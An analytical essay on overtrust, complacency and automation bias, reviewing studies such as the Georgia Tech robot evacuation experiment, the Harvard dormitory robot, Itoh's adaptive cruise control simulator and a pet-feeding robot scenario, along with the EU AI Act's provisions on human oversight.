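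In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three other concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argue that a large body of experiments supports all three, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and that evidence could disprove claims about them. They also insist that these concepts are distinct from performance, which is essential for overtrust. If trust were just a description of how well people perform, calling an accident a case of overtrust would only restate that the accident happened.

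Their reply doesn't directly defend the concept of complacency, but Moray and Inagaki's standard provides a defence of sorts. If complacency means checking less often than an optimal observer would, a researcher can show that a claim of complacency is false by finding that the person checked often enough. Dekker cites Moray and Inagaki as having shown that complacency is "nonsense", but this seems to overstate their case, since a standard for proving complacency is only useful if complacency can be proved. Their argument undermines the habit of inferring complacency from a bad outcome.

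The definition still doesn't explain why people check too little. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* tries to explain this with a computer model of human performance built from simple connected units. The model reproduces the basic drop in monitoring, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. It may match these known results and still be wrong about the cause, but its mechanism is explicit enough to test.

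Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since widened the criticism to the whole field, which they think treats people as unreliable parts of a machine. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. She observed that engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Only a skilled operator would know what to look for.

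Hollnagel and Dekker's example of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that monitoring can fail when nobody is complacent. Software pushed the aircraft's nose down in two fatal accidents. Before the first, the manufacturer had not told pilots or airlines that the software existed, so the pilots on that flight could not have overtrusted it or neglected to check it. Such criticism doesn't show that complacency never happens, but it is a good reason to ask what a person could have known before asking how often they checked the automation.

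### Telling the three apart

A driver who believes that adaptive cruise control will brake for a stopped queue may watch the road carefully, see the queue, and wait for the car to slow down. This driver overtrusts the car but is not complacent, and looking more often would not help. The drivers who crashed in Itoh's simulator were also awake and looking ahead. This is not clearly automation bias either, because the car has given no wrong instruction or reading that the driver could trust over their own eyes.

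An operator can be complacent without overtrusting the automation. For example, a control-room operator might know exactly how often an alarm system misses a fault and still check the gauges only a quarter as often as they should because they are tired at four in the morning. Complacency here describes only how much a person checks, without the smugness that the everyday word suggests. More than seventy years of vigilance research has shown that attention declines during long periods of monitoring even in motivated people, so shorter shifts may be a better remedy than telling operators to pay more attention.

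If this operator misses a fault that the alarm also missed, Skitka's definition counts the miss as an omission error and therefore as automation bias. It would be clearer to classify these errors by their cause. The operator was complacent if they never looked at the gauge, but weighed the evidence badly if they saw the needle in the red and dismissed it because the alarm was silent.

Many of Skitka's participants fit the last case, a user who doubts the machine and obeys it anyway. On average they thought the aid was less accurate than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They may still have trusted it when they pressed the button, whatever they wrote on the questionnaire later. In Lee and See's terms, their trust in a particular instruction may have differed from their trust in the aid overall. Nobody asked them at that moment, so some may have overtrusted individual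 instructions, and others may have pressed the button without forming any expectation.

| Notion | What goes wrong | What a researcher has to compare | Example without the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust (capability account) | Expectation | What the person expects and what the system can do | An alert driver waits for the car to brake for a stopped queue |
| Complacency | Attention | How often the person checks and how often an optimal observer would | A tired operator knows the alarms' failure rate but rarely looks at the gauges |
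| Automation bias | Weighing of evidence | What the person does and what all the available information supports | A student who doubts the aid follows it against an accurate gauge |

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) describe trusting an "intelligent" technology as, in a sense, a more extreme version of automation bias. They define automation bias as deferring to automated technology when faced with conflicting information. This definition covers commission errors but leaves out most omission errors.

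The comparison fits some of their cases, such as the evacuee who follows a robot away from an exit sign, deferring to a machine despite conflicting information. But "more extreme" implies that overtrust and automation bias lie on one scale, so that a person with a lot of automation bias would end up overtrusting. Yet Skitka's participants followed the aid very often while underrating it. The driver waiting for the cruise control to brake may never have had conflicting information before that day.

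It seems that expecting too much of a robot and dismissing evidence against it can each cause the other. People who expect too much have a reason to dismiss the evidence, and as long as they keep dismissing it, they won't learn that their expectations are too high.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has made automation bias a legal term. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

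This definition is broader than Skitka's because it describes a habit of relying on the system and doesn't mention other information. A clerk who approves every recommendation without opening the file would qualify, and so would one who reads the file and defers to the system anyway. Article 14 addresses overtrust separately by requiring that overseers be able to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations. The same provision covers monitoring the system's operation, where complacency would show.

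Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

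Skitka's second experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias helps but is not enough. Students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions than other students, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions they received and missed just as many unannounced events. A provider could therefore meet a requirement to raise awareness with a training slide and leave most of the problem in place.

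For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but this is limited evidence against the rule because the pairs shared one screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Two officers who each compare the photographs without knowing the other's answer would be more independent, although both would still know that the machine had found a match.

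## When following a robot is not overtrust

Skitka's students often followed an aid they doubted, so following a machine doesn't always show that a person trusts it. This matters when interpreting the fire-alarm experiment, probably the best-known evidence that people overtrust robots.

### The fire-alarm experiment

Paul Robinette ran the experiment at Georgia Tech for his doctorate, and *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports the results. A robot met each participant and led them to a meeting room. It went straight there for half of the 26 people in the main study and performed badly for the other half. According to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, it led people into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout.

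While participants read an article and completed a survey in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with harmless artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and used its white arms as pointers. According to a news release from GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute where Robinette worked, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway participants had entered through was in another direction and had exit signs.

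All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it.

They then tried other failures in smaller exploratory studies. The robot stopped moving for several participants, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. It pointed others to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

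Wagner and colleagues, who include Robinette, later gave totals for all the conditions. Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. That makes 40 out of 42, the often-quoted 95 per cent. Since 13 of the 29 came from the main study, the other 16 must have come from the exploratory studies, and 14 of those must have followed or stood by the robot. Someone who stands beside a robot pointing to a dark room hasn't gone where it pointed, and may be waiting for better advice.

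Later experiments found similar behaviour. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a procedure in which a robot leads a person to a room, an alarm sounds after four minutes, and the robot directs the person to a more distant exit they don't know. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that 95.28 per cent of participants followed a robot to such an exit, which matches the earlier 95 per cent by coincidence. The researchers ran 112 people, but no whole number out of 112 gives 95.28 per cent, so they presumably excluded a few from the calculation.

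Following a robot to a distant exit is weak evidence of overtrust if the robot has given no reason to doubt it. A good guide robot might avoid the nearest exit because of a crowd or a fire, and an evacuee usually can't check for either.

### Was following the robot a mistake?

The main study has a similar problem. The robot pointed to a real exit, and smoke filled the hallway back to the entrance, so in a real fire the familiar route might have been more dangerous. The people who had seen the robot get lost had reason to doubt it, but it had eventually reached the right room. They could reasonably have concluded that it was slow but could still find an exit.

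The robot's capability is also unclear, because the operator decided whether it would succeed. The robot had no error rate of its own for participants to overestimate, but the researchers could vary the evidence each participant saw.

The dark room is a better candidate for overtrust because the robot offered no visible way out there and the known route was safe. But few people took part in that condition, and those who did not leave by the known route did not necessarily walk into the dark room.

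Wagner and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether trust was involved at all. Most participants noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but some may not have seen it as a sign of how the robot would behave in an emergency. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. If these participants didn't realise they had a choice, the situation may not meet the group's four conditions for trust.

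They still conclude that people trust autonomous robots too much in at least some situations. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Wagner suggests that researchers should now ask how to stop people trusting rescue robots too much. That is a sensible question for designers, who have to plan for people who will follow a broken robot for any reason, but it doesn't establish that people followed the robot because they trusted it.

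### A robot at the dormitory door

In the field experiment reported in *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and people did not know about the experiment until afterwards. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

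| Situation | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot disguised as a food courier asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

In 15 of the 72 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those (87 per cent) they helped it anyway. Wagner and colleagues describe the 15 as participants, but they were 8 people alone and 7 groups. People helped in 29 of the other 57 trials (51 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.078).

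Booth and colleagues use two definitions of overtrust, which give different results in the bomb cases. Under the first, a person overtrusts a robot if they believe, without foundation, that it will not deceive them or put them at risk. Under the second, overtrust occurs whenever a robot gets into a secure area with someone's help. A student who suspects a bomb and holds the door doesn't believe the robot is free of risk, so the student overtrusts it only under the second definition. That definition would also count a student who lets in a real courier robot delivering cookies.

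It is unclear how seriously the students took the idea of a bomb. The researchers thought the students weren't joking, but the researchers' count included remarks from the interview as well as from the encounter. The interview asked about concerns, so some students may have thought of a bomb only when asked. A person can also mention a bomb while thinking it extremely unlikely, and if that estimate is accurate, they haven't misjudged the risk. In 18 trials people declined the interview and so had less chance to mention a bomb, which may have distorted the comparison.

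Trust probably played some part. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38). But Booth and colleagues also suggest that people may find it rude to shut a robot out, or may assume that someone else will deal with the danger. One woman let the robot in only so that she could share the video on Snapchat. People also tend to let other people through doors. In a US government test around 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

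### Odd requests

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, which according to Booth and colleagues included throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot.

Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The nature of the request did make a difference, such as whether its effects could be undone. Booth and colleagues add that people were less likely to carry out irrevocable requests.

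This is hard to reconcile with blind trust, because participants noticed the faults and took some account of the damage they might do. It is also unclear what capability they would have overestimated, since pouring juice into a plant pot requires no skill from the robot. A participant would overtrust the robot here only by wrongly believing that the request reflected what the plant's owner wanted. Someone who thought the request was silly and complied to be agreeable would not believe that.

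### Six other explanations

Suppose a robot gives a wrong direction and a person acts on it. They may have expected too much of the robot because they were careless, but there are at least six other explanations. The accounts of overtrust treat them differently:

| Explanation | Trust beyond capability | Misjudged risk | Misplaced reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or misreading | No | No | Only to an onlooker |
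| Accurate trust and a rare failure | No | No | Only if the outcome decides |
| Reasonable trust in misleading evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obedience or politeness | No | No | Yes |
| Faith in the experimenter | No | No, if the person is right that they are safe | Only if the danger were real |
| No perceived choice | Possibly | No, because the conditions for trust fail | Yes |

The simplest case is a slip, where a person follows the robot by mistake. An evacuee may intend to go back the way they came but turn the wrong way in the smoke, or may misread where the robot's arms are pointing. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes tests of several robot designs, in which a changing display combined with arm gestures gave the clearest directions. A person who misreads even a clear signal is mistaken about what it means, but someone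 watching couldn't tell this from trust.

If a robot finds the exit 99 times in 100 and an evacuee expects exactly that, the evacuee is not overtrusting it, even when it leads them to a locked door. This is easy to forget in hindsight. Suppose 900 evacuees follow such a robot with accurate expectations, and another 100 follow a robot that they also believe is right 99 times in 100, but that is right only 60 times. The good robot misleads 9 people and the poor one misleads 40. An investigator who looks only at these 49 people and concludes that all of them overtrusted would be wrong about 9, and would miss the 60 people who overtrusted the poor robot but got out safely. To avoid both mistakes, the investigator has to ask what each evacuee expected before the outcome was known.

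Misleading evidence can give a person good reason to hold a wrong expectation. Booth and colleagues invented a delivery company called Robot Grub, with a website, and put its name on a transparent box containing a well-known local brand of cookies. Almost everyone who met this version of the robot thought it was delivering cookies. Had it been carrying something dangerous, those who let it in would have overtrusted it under every account of overtrust, even though they had been given a fairly convincing story. Wagner (2021) notes that a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. An evacuee has no way of knowing when the map was last updated. People can also be misled without a robot. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public announcements told people to return to their desks.

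Obedience can look like trust because the same features encourage both. GTRI reports the researchers' guess that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. According to Booth and colleagues, several participants said they followed it because of its illuminated sign, which read "Emergency Guide Robot". A person who treats a robot as an authority may believe it knows the way, and that belief about its capability may be excessive. But they may also do as they are told without forming any belief about whether it knows the way. Wagner (2021) recommends that designers make evacuation robots authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, so that people will leave quickly. If the design works, some people will obey a broken robot because it was designed to be obeyed, and it would be unfair to blame their judgement.

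A 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, described by Wagner and colleagues, suggests that social pressure affects whether people obey a robot. Participants were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it told them over video from another room. If they had obeyed only because they thought the robot knew best, its location should have made little difference.

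Trust in the experimenter is especially hard to rule out in a laboratory, because volunteers know they are in an experiment and can reasonably assume that a university won't let them get hurt. In the fire-alarm study this was correct, since the smoke was harmless and a participant who took a wrong turn would have lost almost nothing. A participant who assumed this judged the risk accurately, and trusted the researchers rather than the robot. Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. But only 2 of the 42 people neither followed nor stood by the robot, so any difference between the two groups would have been very hard to detect.

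Finally, a person may see no alternative to following the robot. Wagner and colleagues found that many people missed the exit sign, whereas Booth and colleagues write that some followed the robot despite knowing a straightforward way out. Both can be true because someone can miss a sign and still remember the door they came in by. In the risk framework, a person who sees no alternative isn't trusting the robot, so they can't be overtrusting it. The capability account doesn't require an alternative, so someone who sees only one way to go can still overtrust the robot if they are wrongly certain that way leads outside.

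A participant might follow the robot partly out of politeness and partly because it seemed to know the way. The experiments were not designed to separate these reasons. A new study could start to do so by asking participants, before the robot points anywhere, how likely it is to lead them out, and by giving some of them the same direction on a plain sign.

### Is overtrust a fault?

In ordinary speech, telling someone they trusted a machine too much is a criticism. But the driver of a car whose maker keeps its limits secret, or a student deceived by a fake courier, may have done nothing wrong. One could reserve the word "overtrust" for people who should have known better, or use it for any mismatch between what people expect of a machine and what it can do, and treat blame as a separate question.

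*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system's trustworthiness changed. If the trust would stay the same, it is unwarranted, even if the system happens to deserve it.

The fire-alarm experiment comes close to this test. The researchers varied how well the robot guided people, and everyone followed it in both conditions. If following showed trust, then the trust of the 13 people with the good robot also looks unwarranted, because people like them followed a bad one. Those 13 would not count as overtrusting under a definition based only on mismatch.

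The groups were small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 18. The researchers also recorded what people did, so participants' trust may have fallen without changing their decisions, as it did in the maze experiments and in Salem's study.

People do respond to evidence in other settings. Wagner (2021) describes an online simulation in which a robot had guided participants to a meeting room and then, in an emergency, offered to lead them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left:

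| What the participant had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| Robot's mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% |
| Robot's mistake and crowd running the other way | Under 12% |

In the on-screen experiment, people's willingness to follow depended on how the robot had performed, and even more on what other people were doing. This is roughly what one would expect if their trust was at least partly warranted. It isn't clear whether the difference from the physical experiment comes from the smoke, the presence of a real robot, or the ease of clicking a different way on a screen. Wagner admits that physical experiments meant to check the laboratory's simulations have had mixed results.

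Warranted trust can't replace the existing accounts, though, because trust can be warranted and still excessive. Suppose a person expects a 95 per cent success rate from a robot that achieves 85, and 75 per cent from one that achieves 65. Their trust is warranted in that it follows the robots' capability, but it is ten points too high both times. Unwarranted trust also isn't always careless. The students who let in the robot posing as a courier had reasonable grounds for doing so, but those grounds had nothing to do with whether it was safe.

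It therefore seems best to define overtrust as a mismatch between a person's trust and the system's real quality, and to ask separately whether that quality shaped the trust and whether the person could have known better. Engineers need to correct a mismatch no matter who is to blame for it. A definition that required the person to be at fault would also exclude cases where the manufacturer misled the customer. The drawback is that "overtrust" will still sound like an accusation, so an accident report that uses the word should state what the person could have known.

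### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

The home healthcare study *Who Should I Believe?* shows how much a researcher has to establish before calling a decision overtrust. Its 176 participants watched a scripted video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a robot announces that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication. The user remembers that the time should be 5 PM. Participants then chose what they would do as the user.

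| Decision | Participants |
|---|---|
| Take the medication at 4 PM, as the robot advises | 113 |
| Take it at 5 PM, as the user remembers | 53 |
| Don't take it | 1 |
| Other | 9 |

The researchers never establish which time was correct, so nobody can say whether the 113 were wrong to rely on the robot or the 53 rejected good advice.

They also don't give the robot's error rate, which could change the answer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 occasions, the person remembers the time correctly on 900 and the robot is correct on 980, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The robot will be right and the person wrong on 98 occasions, and the person will be right and the robot wrong on 18, so when they disagree, a listener should side with the robot. If the robot is correct on only 800 occasions, those numbers become 80 and 180, and the listener should side with the person.

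Of the participants who chose one of the two times, 68 per cent sided with the robot. The researchers compared this share with 50 per cent and found a significant difference, which shows that participants preferred the robot's time but not that they were wrong to do so. If the two possible errors are equally harmful, nearly everyone in a well-informed group should choose whichever source is more likely to be right, so an even split would suggest that about half of them were mistaken.

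Applying the risk account also requires knowing the possible harm. An hour makes little difference for many medicines but could matter for some, and the summary of the scenario doesn't name the medicine. Participants might have wanted to read the packet or call a pharmacist, which could have been better than choosing either time.

Participants' explanations give more insight into their reasoning:

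| Most likely reason for the disagreement | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| A fault in the robot or its settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

People mostly followed the robot when they blamed the user's memory and mostly didn't when they suspected the robot or another person. This looks more like weighing evidence than blind acceptance, although they gave their reasons after choosing and may have made those reasons fit their choices.

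The researchers see overtrust in the 28 people who suspected the robot or a third party and still chose 4 PM. These are the strongest cases for overtrust, but even they are ambiguous. A person might think a malfunction 40 per cent likely, a memory error 35 per cent and a new prescription 25 per cent. A malfunction is then the most likely single reason, but the robot still has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Similarly, a partner who edited the schedule may have been entering the doctor's latest instructions. If some of the 28 did think the robot was probably wrong and obeyed it anyway, automation bias would describe them better than overtrust.

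The trust questionnaire results are also inconclusive. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who chose the robot's time rated its performance 4.68 on average, compared with 4.25 among those who chose the remembered time, and the difference was not significant.

To test whether people overtrust such a robot, researchers could show participants how often the robot and the user had each been right in the past, ask how likely each was to be right this time, and include a prescription label that later shows which was right.

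## How overtrust develops

Overtrust probably develops differently depending on how much experience a person has with the machine. A driver forms some idea of what adaptive cruise control can do from an advertisement or a salesperson and then uses it on hundreds of journeys, whereas an evacuee usually first encounters a guide robot when the alarm goes off.

### A model of growing trust

Ullrich and colleagues describe in four steps how experience can lead to overtrust. Engineers design a system for certain tasks and surroundings, and test it there with some tolerance for deviations. Most relevant conditions, such as task difficulty, cluster around an average, so the system usually succeeds and failures are rare. Each use shapes the person's impression of the system, and because nearly every use goes well, trust rises until it exceeds what the system warrants. The person then starts using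 the system in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as on a winding mountain road, where failures are more likely.

Ullrich and colleagues call the rise in trust inevitable, but it is not obvious why trust should rise past the calibrated level. If a system succeeds on 99 journeys out of 100, a driver whose expectation of success rises towards 99 per cent is becoming better calibrated. To overtrust the system, the driver has to go beyond the evidence, either by treating a very good record as perfect or by assuming it holds on roads where they have never used the system.

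In one of their examples of the second kind, a mother stops holding her child's hand near traffic because the child has never run into the street. She may think the child understands the danger, when there has never been a ball or a friend on the other side to run to.

### The pet-feeding experiment

To test the model, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine a 28-day safari holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to another village, where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week. The cat could survive only two and a half days without food, so it died if a participant chose the jungle on all three days.

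| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the participants, 64 (58.2 per cent) lost the cat. Pet owners lost it less often than other people (51 per cent against 63), but the difference was not significant.

Before the holiday, participants had watched a video of the robot preparing food correctly or badly, and had read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The video made a large difference at first, with average trust of 6.5 after a good demonstration and 3.5 after a bad one. A week later the gap had narrowed, with averages of 7.6 and 6.8. Reviews had a smaller effect on trust, which disappeared within a week. After the failures, however, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than those who had read bad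 ones (2.98 against 3.87), perhaps because they felt more let down.

Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many lost the cat. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that participants largely ignored both or responded to them only temporarily. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the video. The gap in trust was still 0.9 points in week 3, and 64 per cent of people who saw the good demonstration lost the cat, compared with 52 per cent of those who saw the bad one. A study of 110 people can't rule out a real difference of that size.

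### Was it overtrust?

Ullrich and colleagues count anyone who skipped the check as overtrusting. They raise the main objection, that the design might be "unfair" because everybody would trust a machine that had worked so many times. They reply that real life follows the same pattern, since someone can ski in an avalanche area many times without trouble and then die there. This is a good defence of the scenario's realism, but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly.

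Participants saw the result of a feeding only on days they checked, so the average participant had seen about eight successes by the end of week 3. Over the whole holiday the robot fed the cat on 25 days out of 28, or 89 per cent. A trust rating of 7.8 out of 10 can't be converted exactly to a success rate, but it isn't obviously higher than 89 per cent. On the capability account, it is therefore hard to show that the average participant overtrusted the robot even just before it failed.

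The risk account is less favourable to the participants. A participant might have thought that the robot failed one day in ten and that each day was independent of the last, so the chance of three failures in a row was one in a thousand. But a feeder that jams today will probably still be jammed tomorrow, so the real chance is much closer to one in ten. Someone who overlooked this underestimated the danger to the cat, even if they were right about how often the robot worked.

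Participants could also have removed the danger by checking every second day, which takes 3.5 checks a week on average and would have caught the fault by the second missed feeding. They came close to this rate in the first week, then checked less often. Whether the extra jungle trips were worth the risk depends on how much a person cares about the cat. The cat was imaginary, which Ullrich and colleagues accept as a limitation.

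The people who saw the bad demonstration are the clearest candidates for overtrust. If they had counted it alongside eight successful feedings, they would have estimated one failure in nine, very close to the robot's real rate of three in 28. Yet their trust nearly caught up with everyone else's within a week, and about half of them lost the cat.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking may also have played a part. A person who would rather see the jungle than check the robot has a motive to believe it is reliable. In that case, the decision not to check comes first and the trust follows. The experiment can't show which came first, because trust rose and checks fell over the same weeks.

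### The ripple effect

Itoh gave drivers a much longer run of successes. Twelve people came to a driving simulator for about an hour on each of four days and completed 70 drives each, using the adaptive cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.25 G. Itoh asked them to use it as much as possible. They knew that its braking had a limit, but not what the limit was or that the system ignored stationary vehicles. Every drive ended at a traffic jam:

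| What happened ahead | Drives per person | Could the system cope? | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead braked at 0.1 or 0.2 G | 60 | Yes, down to 5 km/h | None |
| The vehicle ahead braked at 0.35 G | 7 | No | 3 in 84 |
| A slow vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the stopped queue | 2 | No | 0 in 24 |
| A fast vehicle ahead did the same at the end of a 20-minute drive | 1 | No | 1 in 12 |

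Each of the four crashes involved a different driver. Video of their faces showed that they were looking ahead and were not drowsy or distracted, but they braked too late. The driver who hit the stopped queue said afterwards that they had expected the system to slow the car somewhat.

Itoh attributes overtrust to a ripple effect, in which trust earned in easy situations spreads to harder ones. Two of the twelve drivers never relied on the system much and braked as soon as the vehicle ahead slowed down. Most of the others braked later and later in the gentle drives as the days passed, leaving more of the braking to the car. The three who crashed during hard braking had also braked later than other participants in the easier drives. After a crash or a near miss, drivers braked earlier, both in the next few hard-braking drives and in the next moderate drive.

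The fourth driver braked later and later in the hard drives without crashing, then ran into the stopped queue on the last day. The three who had already crashed braked early for the same queue. Itoh suggests that they might also have hit it if it had come before their first crash.

The same reasoning may explain why some drivers expect the car to brake for a stationary vehicle. They have repeatedly seen the system respond to vehicles that were stopping. To a person, a stopping vehicle looks much like one that has already stopped, but the system treats the two quite differently.

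Extending trust in this way makes sense between people. A supervisor gives a new employee an easy task, sees it done well, and tries a harder one, and the employee's skills grow along the way. Itoh points out that an automated system does not grow as a person does. The cruise control in the simulator did not, though some cars can now improve through software updates. Even then, a driver's good experiences do not make the car improve.

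The evidence for the ripple effect is suggestive but not strong. Four crashes among twelve people are too few to say much about who crashes and why. Itoh also treats each drive as a separate observation in the statistical tests (444 for one type of drive), although all the drives came from the same twelve people. This makes the difference between the drivers who crashed and the rest look more certain than it is.

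Itoh also found a correlation of 0.54 between drivers' speeds when they braked in a hard drive and in the moderate drive before it. But a person who habitually brakes late will do so in both, without any trust spreading from one to the other. The reaction to crashes is better evidence, because a fixed habit wouldn't change after a crash. However, it shows caution spreading from hard situations to easier ones, and the ripple effect would require confidence to spread from easier situations to harder ones. The fourth driver's gradual change fits that description, but it is evidence from only one person.

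The simulated car gave no alert when it was braking as hard as it could. Itoh left the alert out so that drivers wouldn't simply react to it, but acknowledges that real systems may provide one. Itoh also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the same overtrust occurs on real roads and that nobody has verified the ripple effect quantitatively.

### What a run of successes can show

Both experiments depend on how much a person can learn from a machine that hasn't failed yet. Suppose that a system fails with the same probability $p$ every time, and that one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

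$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 (feedings the average participant had seen by week 3) | 31% |
| 60 (easy drives in Itoh's experiment) | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After eight successes, then, a person can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in three, though that is a worst case. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to make a best guess when someone starts with no idea of the failure rate. After $n$ successes and no failures, it puts the chance of failure next time at $1/(n+2)$, or 10 per cent after eight successes. It was therefore reasonable for a participant to expect the feeding robot to work about nine times in ten, but the evidence didn't justify certainty.

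A car can complete many journeys without failing and still be less reliable than people might think. A commuter who drives twice a day takes five months to complete 300 journeys. Even if the car never fails in that time, its true failure rate could be 1 per cent, which would mean about seven failures a year.

The bound also applies only to situations like those the driver has seen. A driver who saw Itoh's system succeed in all 60 easy drives could conclude that it probably fails less than 5 per cent of the time when the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 0.2 G, but would have learned nothing about braking at 0.35 G, where the system could not prevent a crash however reliably it worked.

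Real journeys mix easy and hard situations. Suppose that a hard one arises on one journey in a thousand and that the system always fails there. A driver has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 journeys without meeting one. The upper bound of 1 per cent is still correct for this driver, because the overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but only while they keep to the same sort of roads. If the successes encourage them to use the system on mountain roads where hard situations arise on one journey in ten, the failure rate becomes a hundred times higher, and the 300 successes are not evidence of how the system performs there. The last step of the model by Ullrich and colleagues therefore seems the most dangerous, since people change how they use the system because of evidence that no longer applies after the change.

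Drivers may also overestimate how often a system has worked. Someone who brakes early throughout a journey never finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself, but may remember the system as having worked. Drivers would have to test a system near its limits to discover them, and few would want to do that with their own car.

Ullrich and colleagues consider countering overtrust by interrupting the run of successes with harmless, preprogrammed failures. For example, a coffee machine could pour too much water about every third time so that its owner learns to keep an eye on it. They concede that this would annoy customers and damage the manufacturer's reputation. Random failures in cruise control would also make drivers trust it less everywhere, including behind moving vehicles, where it works well, without teaching them that it does not respond to stationary ones.

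### A simulated team

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reports that trust can stay high when a machine fails often, but the finding comes from a computer simulation with no human participants. Five simulated people and five simulated robots work through tasks for 2,000 steps, each representing about a minute. Each simulated person's trust is a number from 0 to 100, which the program adjusts after successes and failures and when a robot communicates with that person.

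| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |

Kalluri emphasises that the unreliable robots ended with the highest trust and the lowest success rate, and calls this a dangerous case of overtrust. But trust in them started at 70, compared with 50 in the baseline, and rose by only 3 points. It rose by 9 points in the baseline and 18 with the most reliable robots. The unreliable robots were trusted most at the end mainly because Kalluri set trust in them high at the start. When Kalluri varied one setting at a time, reliability affected trust more than any other setting.

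Trust didn't fall even when two thirds of the tasks failed, because the program's rules made gains in trust outweigh losses in every scenario, although a single failure counted for more than a single success. Real people may lose trust more easily. In the pet-feeding experiment, average trust fell by more than half after three failures, although losing a cat is a more serious failure than most.

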